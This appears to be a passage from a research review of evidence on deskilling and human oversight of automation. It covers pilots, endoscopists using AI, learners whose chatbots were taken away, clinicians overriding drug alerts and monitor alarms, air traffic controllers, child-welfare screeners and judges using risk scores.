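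Many airlines might not notice a decline. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both figures). About 30% admitted knowing little about their pilots' proficiency in manual flight. Some said that pilots avoid flying by hand because any deviation would appear in the airline's flight-data monitoring, and that less experienced pilots practise least. The survey did not test pilots, so it is poor evidence of a crisis. A separate analysis of flight data from one airline outside Europe found that 25% to 30% of pilots began using a lot of rudder after they disconnected the autopilot on approach. Those pilots may have lost some skill or may always have flown that way.

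All of these pilots had the same formal duty to take over when the automation failed. Their ability to do so seems to have depended on how recently they had practised, which fits the first half of the claim being tested.

### Colonoscopy without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist draws a camera back through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes them.

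In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published what became the most widely discussed evidence that using AI in colonoscopy erodes endoscopists' skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes the study. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the date of each examination determined whether they used it. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

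The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before they began using AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of endoscopists who continued without AI, so they could not separate its effect from that of anything else that changed in the same months.

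The patients differed between the two periods, which Zhou calls a major concern. The most obvious difference, however, should have raised the detection rate, because the later group had more men (45%, up from 38%) and men were more likely to have adenomas. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27% before adjustment and by 31% after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. Unrecorded differences could still matter. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. If staff steered patients who were more likely to have adenomas towards the AI, the unassisted rate would have fallen without any change in the endoscopists.

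Budzyń and colleagues also did not report withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends drawing the camera back and looking for growths. Endoscopists who hurry find fewer growths, so if withdrawals became shorter after the AI was introduced, the endoscopists may have become less patient rather than less skilled.

Another objection, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* raises, is that the fall in the detection rate is hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss, because neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. I put less weight on this than the paper does. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which matches the relative fall in the detection rate and narrowly missed statistical significance. The average number of advanced adenomas barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, but they were so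 rare that the data are compatible with a rise or fall of nearly half.

The timing is a better reason to doubt that the endoscopists lost skill. They had an average of 28 years' experience and still performed some examinations without AI, so forgetting is an unlikely way to lose a fifth of their detection rate within three months. Their effort or attention could more easily have changed that fast.

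In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the endoscopists had reallocated their skill. They argue that when a tool reliably spots growths, the endoscopist can spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities that people need when the tool is absent or wrong. They go too far in treating the study as proof that reallocation is already happening, since Budzyń and colleagues did not measure where the endoscopists directed their attention.

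In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while AI was on, as if waiting for it to mark something. This could become a habit, but the experiment did not test whether endoscopists still move their eyes less once the AI is off.

In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials must now establish whether the effect is real. They also raised a problem for earlier trials of AI. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 30% of patients before AI is introduced, and using it lowers their unassisted rate to 25%. If their rate with AI is 32%, a trial comparing their assisted and unassisted rates will show a gain of 7 percentage points, although detection has risen only 2 points from the original 30%.

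#### Two studies that found no decline

Okumura and colleagues looked for the same effect over a much longer period and did not find it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at one centre, which installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They also separated endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived from those with lower detection rates.

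Okumura and colleagues tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves up or down with each examination, so that a lasting change in performance appears as a change in slope. Both groups of endoscopists improved when using AI. Without it, the stronger group also improved, and the weaker group showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that unassisted detection had not declined.

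Their study has several advantages over the Polish one. Three years leave far more time for skill to fade, and patients in the two kinds of room were seen at the same clinic in the same months. But it comes from a single centre, and every endoscopist there could gain experience over that time. This learning could hide a small loss of skill caused by AI, especially among those who were still improving.

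*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure stands in for the adenoma detection rate and needs no laboratory analysis.

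| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on. After it was removed, their detection was no different from the first phase after adjusting for differences between patients, so they had neither lost skill nor learned from the AI. The experienced group's detection did not change significantly in any phase. Their odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but overlaps its confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

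Pedersen and colleagues followed the same endoscopists throughout, but they too had no group that never used AI. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The outcome excluded polyps under 5 mm, so the study would miss a drop in detection limited to those. The AI did not raise the experienced group's detection even while it was on, so that group may never have come to depend on it.

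#### Why better assisted detection does not settle the dispute

*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a much larger study of US veterans' hospitals, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. It compared detection rates at facilities with and without AI devices, rather than measuring skill with the AI switched off. The rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly selected facilities that received the devices, and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without them.

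This is good evidence that having the devices available improves detection, but nobody switched them off afterwards to test the endoscopists alone. An endoscopist whose unassisted detection rate fell from 50% to 45% could still reach 55% with the device. An editorial published with the study warned that the devices could hide a lack of skill among trainees until someone removes them. The unassisted rate matters to patients only when the device fails or when the endoscopist has to find a type of growth that it misses. In this study, the devices did not improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of polyp.

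### Experiments that take AI away

Experimenters can avoid the problem of changing patients and clinics by randomly assigning who gets AI and then testing everyone without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did this in three experiments with 1,222 online participants. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems with or without a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

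The first experiment exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. The control group therefore lost about a quarter of its members and the AI group only 3%, which left more weak participants in the AI group. For the second experiment, the researchers selected people with a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% against the control group's 89% and skipped more questions.

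Scores seemed to depend on how people used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. However, people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, even though their scores on the first test were similar.

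Participants used the AI for only 10 to 15 minutes and took the final test immediately afterwards. Adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in that time. Participants' pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so they could give up without losing money. The results fit reduced effort or missed warm-up practice better than lost skill, and Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

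Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all of the code. The developers who had used the assistant did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's higher scores to the errors its members had run into and fixed themselves.

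The recordings show six ways developers used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, depending on the pattern. Those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged between 24% and 39%. Only a handful of developers followed each pattern, and they again chose it themselves.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and others with a tutoring version that had safeguards to protect learning. When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the ordinary one did 17% worse than students who had never had access. The safeguards largely removed this harm. The researchers suggest that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a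 crutch during practice.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, August 2026) found a smaller negative effect in a logic-puzzle experiment. The 124 participants put six objects in order from a set of clues. They solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object and deducted 0.1 or 0.18 of a point, depending on the group. In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group with the smaller deduction took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had no AI access and 87 for the group with the larger deduction.

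Nearly everyone improved during the session, so the cheap help seems to have slowed learning but not reversed it. People who spent more of the middle phase working on their own improved more, while the number of help requests did not predict improvement once the analysis controlled for initial ability. Wu and colleagues do not treat the link between working alone and improvement as causal, because they did not assign people to work alone for longer.

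*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers on Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower growth in skill, but not among programmers linked to the rosters of two elite contests. Calculators offer some reassurance, since they improved students' skills in two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. But a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can do the whole problem.

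### Four explanations for lower unassisted performance

An operator's score can drop because they have stopped trying or because they have lost the skill. The difference matters if they are the fallback, because an alarm may get them trying again at once but will not bring back a lost skill.

To detect deskilling, researchers need to test the same people repeatedly and compare them with a similar group that kept working by hand. None of the studies of pilots or endoscopists did both. The colonoscopy studies have repeated measurements but no group without exposure to AI. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots with more and less practice but tested them only once. Their result and Ebbatson's are still the best evidence of deskilling among these studies, because all of these pilots had learned to fly by hand in flight school.

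If people have never learned a skill, a test given before they start will show that they had no skill to lose. Randomly assigning beginners, as Shen and Tamkin and Bastani and colleagues did, can then show whether AI interferes with learning. The results of such experiments cannot be used to predict what happens to an expert with 28 years of practice. Some of Gillen's pilots may also never have learned the skill, since more than half had either never flown an aircraft without a highly automated cockpit or had last done so over ten years earlier.

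*Reduced effort* shows up as skipped problems and hurried work. Liu and colleagues could detect the skipping directly, and withdrawal times might have revealed hurrying in the Polish study. Researchers could also pay people for correct answers after removing the AI. If the gap closes at once, they still had the skill.

With *redirected attention*, people try as hard as before but look at or think about something else. Researchers can detect this by tracking people's eyes, by asking what they are thinking about, as Casner did with pilots, or by measuring how well they do the other parts of the job. For example, if van de Sande and colleagues are right about the Polish endoscopists, those who found fewer adenomas should have become better at exposing the bowel wall or judging which growths to remove.

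Most workplaces collect none of these measurements. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but show only how they use the skills they have, and that controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale. An employer who sees output rise after introducing AI therefore cannot tell from the increase whether staff could still do the work without AI.

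## Records of alarms and overrides in working systems

Employers seldom test what their staff can do without automation, but software that issues warnings often records each warning and what the user did next. Most published records come from hospitals and cover either messages that interrupt a prescriber or alarms from bedside monitors. These records rarely show why someone dismissed a warning or whether that was a mistake.

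### How often prescribers override alerts

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the system may warn of a recorded allergy, an interaction with another drug, or a dose that looks wrong. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. The review added that many overrides may be justified and that harm following an override is not always preventable.

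Recent override rates can be even higher. Prescribers at a large teaching hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they received in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

Many of those overrides were probably reasonable. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded reaction to morphine. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, usually after the allergy was recorded. The researchers estimate that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts, assuming these patients tolerate the drug.

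However, prescribers also overrode 98.8% of the alerts for patients with no record of having received the drug, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. If prescribers had weighed each alert, they would probably have accepted more of these. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often anticipate false alerts and dismiss them with a meaningless reason. The most common reason on record, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", is therefore weak evidence that anyone took precautions. But some patients may have taken the drug elsewhere without trouble, so the similar rates do not prove that overriding had become a habit.

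A hospital's average can also hide large differences between kinds of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital that divided its alerts into three levels. The system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that set off a mandatory alert, 54% for warnings, and 1% for reminders. The figure across all 123,914 alerts was 33%.

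The alert levels covered different kinds of problem, so prescribers may have responded partly to how serious each problem was. But if mandatory alerts also gave them less freedom to proceed, the formal rules caused some of the gap between levels. That would be evidence against the claim that formal roles make little difference.

### What a 90% override rate can mean

Suppose clinicians at three hospitals each receive 1,000 alerts and override 900. An alert is true here if the clinician should have changed the order.

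| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| True alerts accepted | 45 | 5 | 100 |
| True alerts overridden | 5 | 45 | 300 |
| False alerts overridden | 895 | 855 | 600 |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 99% | 95% | 67% |
| Share of true alerts accepted | 90% | 10% | 25% |

Clinicians at Hospital A find nearly all the true alerts among many false ones, so their 90% override rate reflects good judgement. Hospital B's alerts are just as unreliable, but its clinicians do no better than if they had accepted 100 alerts at random. Hospital C's alerts are much more reliable, but its clinicians dismiss three-quarters of the true ones.

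At Hospital B, 95% of overrides are correct, yet clinicians miss nine in ten true alerts. Because most alerts are false, most overrides would be correct whatever the clinicians did. A reviewer would have to examine the accepted alerts as well as the overrides to discover how many true alerts clinicians miss.

### Studies that judged the overrides

Researchers usually judge whether overrides were appropriate by comparing a sample of them with guidelines and the patients' records. In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share judged appropriate depended heavily on the type of alert. It was 63% to 100% for drug allergy alerts, 27% to 88% for kidney function alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Reviewers within each study generally agreed with one another, so careless judging is unlikely to explain these wide ranges. The studies probably differed in their alerts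 or in their criteria for an appropriate override.

In two studies of outpatient prescribing, the override rate alone gave little indication of whether the overrides were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant warnings had already been screened out. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered 4,120 kidney-related alerts. Prescribers overrode 78% of them, but reviewers judged only 29% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate.

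If those samples were representative, clinicians wrongly overrode about 19% of all interaction alerts and 55% of all kidney alerts. The kidney figure is almost three times the interaction figure, although the override rates were only 18 percentage points apart. The true gap could be wider or narrower, because the interaction sample came entirely from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates.

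Of the 158 inappropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts, 34 raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction, and 45 raised the risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. Only five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review checked whether patients came to harm, and all five found more adverse drug events with inappropriate overrides. Masud and colleagues cite research that found a six-fold increase in risk. Accepting the alerts might not have prevented all of that harm, because patients on riskier treatments may be both harder to prescribe for and more likely to suffer a reaction.

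### Alarm counts at the bedside

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

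Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. The share ranged from 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping effectively, to 97% for a type of slow heartbeat. A nurse therefore has good reason to respond to some alarms much faster than to others. One patient produced 45% of the alarms examined, so the overall figure may not be typical of other units.

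A true alarm may also need no action. The researchers confirmed 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds that would warrant treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died. Staff who ignored alarms for this rhythm would therefore be right most of the time but would occasionally miss a life-threatening episode.

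Staff could have prevented some of the alarms. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because the nurse had not adjusted the monitor's limits for that patient. Staff had turned on the pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not time nurses' responses, so they documented conditions that could produce fatigue rather than fatigue itself.

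Other units have reported similar alarm loads. An audit in *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* found 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days, or one every 88 seconds for each occupied bed, and staff acted on 5% of them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. Many of these short alarms would have ended before a nurse could reach the cot, so a lack of response would not mean that staff had ignored them.

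Wearable sensors extend monitoring to patients whose vital signs would otherwise be checked only every few hours, but they seem to bring the same problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerting and classed the effects as negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. In some hospitals, staff deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms. These counts do not show how large the effects were, but they give little reason to expect that newer monitoring equipment will reduce the burden of alarms.

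### Whether responses weaken as alerts accumulate

Evidence of fatigue has to show that clinicians respond less as they receive more alerts, or more false ones.

Ancker and colleagues found that primary care clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them per visit, and when more of those reminders were repeats. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point increase in a clinician's share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of accepting a reminder. The pattern was weaker for drug alerts, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those, which left little room for a further fall.

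Repeated reminders may lower acceptance rates even if clinicians are not fatigued. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats. A clinician with a good reason to decline a reminder may still have that reason when it reappears. The reminders also usually appeared as the clinician opened the patient's record, often to do something else. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts at that moment because they had opened the chart "with a very specific goal".

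Ancker and colleagues also tested desensitisation directly by tracking six new reminders from the month they were introduced. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are a small sample, and the researchers cite a study with the opposite result, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

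Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which conflicts with a simple account of overload. The researchers suspect that this reflects an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took.

Better evidence of fatigue would show that clinicians mishandle important alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe a review of warnings about warfarin, a blood thinner, in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same time. In the study of kidney-related alerts, the 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who received fewer. Reviewers also judged the overrides of the most frequent overriders slightly less appropriate. Treating more patients with kidney disease would expose prescribers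 to more alerts, but that alone does not explain why their overrides were no better justified.

#### Nurses' response times

Response times can show that operators are responding more slowly to alarms, which a count of ignored alarms would miss. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They classed an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were not actionable.

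They then timed how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They compared those times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives the observed median and an estimate from a statistical model, both in minutes:

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, median | Ward, modelled |
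|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, nurses responded more slowly as the number of earlier alarms increased. On the ward, the median response time barely changed, and the delay appeared mainly among the slowest responses. A quarter of ward alarms went unanswered for at least 18 minutes when there had been few earlier alarms, and for at least 58 minutes when there had been 80 or more.

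This study relates nurses' exposure to alarms to their responses, which Drew's counts and the override rates do not. But the sample was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the patients' age and illness. The earlier alarms also came from the same patient, so a nurse may have correctly learned that this child's monitor was unreliable. The nurse's response would then be sensible rather than a result of tiredness.

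A larger study by Bonafide's group did not find the relationship again. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children and adjusted for several factors in their model. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to how quickly nurses responded.

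Other conditions did affect response times. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 if not. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for those with several. Nurses were also slower when the child's family was in the room, perhaps because they expected a relative to call for help.

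Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to signal danger. This explanation fits most of these results better than a general loss of response does. It also supports the first half of the claim under test, since nurses with the same formal duty behaved very differently depending on workload and circumstances. Nurses with at least a year's experience took 8.8 minutes to respond, and newer ones took 4.4. Years of false alarms may have made the experienced nurses less responsive, or those nurses may have learned which alarms could wait.

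Records from three Swedish emergency departments also show that staff still responded quickly to the most serious alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms over two months, 85% of them about technical faults such as a loose sensor. Staff confirmed half of the most severe alarms within 11 seconds, and half of the less severe ones within 132 seconds.

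In the two busier departments, an alarm sounded about every 30 seconds. The researchers estimated that doubling that rate would delay confirmation by about one second for the most severe alarms and 25 seconds for the less severe ones. The one-second delay is trivial, but confirming an alarm on the monitor does not guarantee that anyone has assessed the patient. The researchers also could not tell which alarms were true, so the records do not show whether the slower confirmations put anyone at risk.

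### Air traffic controllers and false conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers also receive many false warnings, but the best-known test of how they respond did not find that they had begun to ignore the true ones. A *conflict alert* warns a controller that two aircraft may soon be closer than the rules allow. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these alerts at US centres handling aircraft en route were nuisance alerts.

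Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks from five facilities to test whether false alerts had produced a "cry-wolf" effect. They examined the flight paths around 497 alerts to see whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how quickly the controller responded, and whether the aircraft came too close (a loss of separation). Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation.

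Controllers often acted before the alert appeared. Their main job is to watch the traffic, so they can see a conflict developing and the alert mostly confirms what they already know. A nurse outside a patient's room can't see the patient and may depend on the alarm to learn that anything has changed. False alerts may therefore do less damage where people have a good independent source of information and a reason to keep using it. That would also limit how far the result applies, because false alerts can do little to weaken a controller's response to alerts the controller never relied on.

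The comparison covers only five facilities, which makes a moderate relationship hard to detect, and the facilities may have differed in traffic or training as well as in false alerts. More than half of the alerts were true, compared with about 1% on the children's ward, so controllers may never have faced a share of false alerts high enough to make them stop responding.

Some air traffic controllers do face a high share of false alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a West African control system issued over 11 months and classified 313 as false. These controllers received only about one alert a day, so comparing them with hospital staff could help separate the effect of a high share of false alerts from the effect of a large number of alerts. But two true alerts are far too few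 to show whether the controllers' responses to real conflicts had slowed.

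## Records of how people review recommendations in daily use

Some software interrupts people with alerts while they are busy with another task. Other software makes recommendations as part of a decision, and a person has to accept, reject or ignore each one. Records of such decisions exist for child-welfare calls, bail hearings, insurance claims and AI agents that write code. How readily people defer varies between these records, and the best evidence against automation bias comes from a software fault in Pennsylvania.

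### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty risk score

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" each report, which means sending a social worker to visit the family. In August 2016 the county gave its call workers a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20, using public records such as the family's earlier welfare cases and criminal history. The tool also labels the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen one out.

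The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores, largely because database queries had returned zeros instead of the values in a family's records. Using data on 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

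Researchers could not ethically show workers false scores about real children, but the fault had done so by accident, creating a natural experiment. Two reports might both show a score of 13 when one should have shown 18. Workers who relied only on the score would screen in both kinds of report equally often.

Workers did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. The social workers' findings support these choices. After visiting, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

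The tool changed which families the workers investigated. Before it arrived, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in 57% of the reports that wrongly carried the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all reports that carried it. Below the highest scores, an inflated score made little difference to how often they screened a report in. They therefore seem to have avoided omission errors better than commission errors, perhaps because they had to go to a supervisor to reject a mandatory label.

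De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. Workers heard the call themselves and could open the underlying records, which were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People who rely on human approval as a check assume these conditions hold, but workers who start their careers with the score may not do as well.

The results show that workers did not defer blindly, but they do not show that workers recognised particular scores as wrong. A worker who relied mostly on the call and only a little on the score would produce the same pattern without noticing any error. Most of the errors were also small. Another weakness is that the researchers recalculated the scores later, after some records had changed. If an investigation added information that raised a family's recalculated score, the worker would seem to have screened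 in that report wisely. The researchers thought such changes mattered less than the database fault.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores

Many US judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations. They still paid attention to the algorithm, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detain.

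It is harder to tell whether the overrides improved outcomes. A released defendant may miss a court date or face a new arrest, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Angelova and colleagues addressed it using the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release many defendants whom stricter judges would detain, so their cases help show how such defendants behave after release. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

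On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and weaker judges had similar experience and overrode the algorithm about as often, so a court could not identify the better judges by counting overrides. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

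Most of these judges relied on the algorithm too little, at least by the standard of preventing misconduct. The study is therefore evidence against widespread automation bias, but also against the assumption that a reviewer who often disagrees with the algorithm provides a useful check.

#### A trial that hid the recommendation

An override rate cannot show how often a judge would have made the same decision without the algorithm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) could measure this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* because they provided the recommendation in randomly selected cases in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The choice was between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

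| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in 70% of cases even when the recommendation was hidden. Showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the three-quarters agreement rate in the right-hand column overstates how often the judge followed the algorithm.

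Random assignment also gets round the selective labels problem. Count a decision as wrong if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The share of wrong decisions is then

share given cash bail + 2 × share given a signature bond who misbehaved − *p*,

where *p* is the unknown share of all defendants who would misbehave on a signature bond. Because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, *p* should be the same in both groups. It cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so they can estimate the difference without knowing either rate.

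Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference. They also found that the algorithm alone would have predicted missed court dates and new violent crime less accurately than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well.

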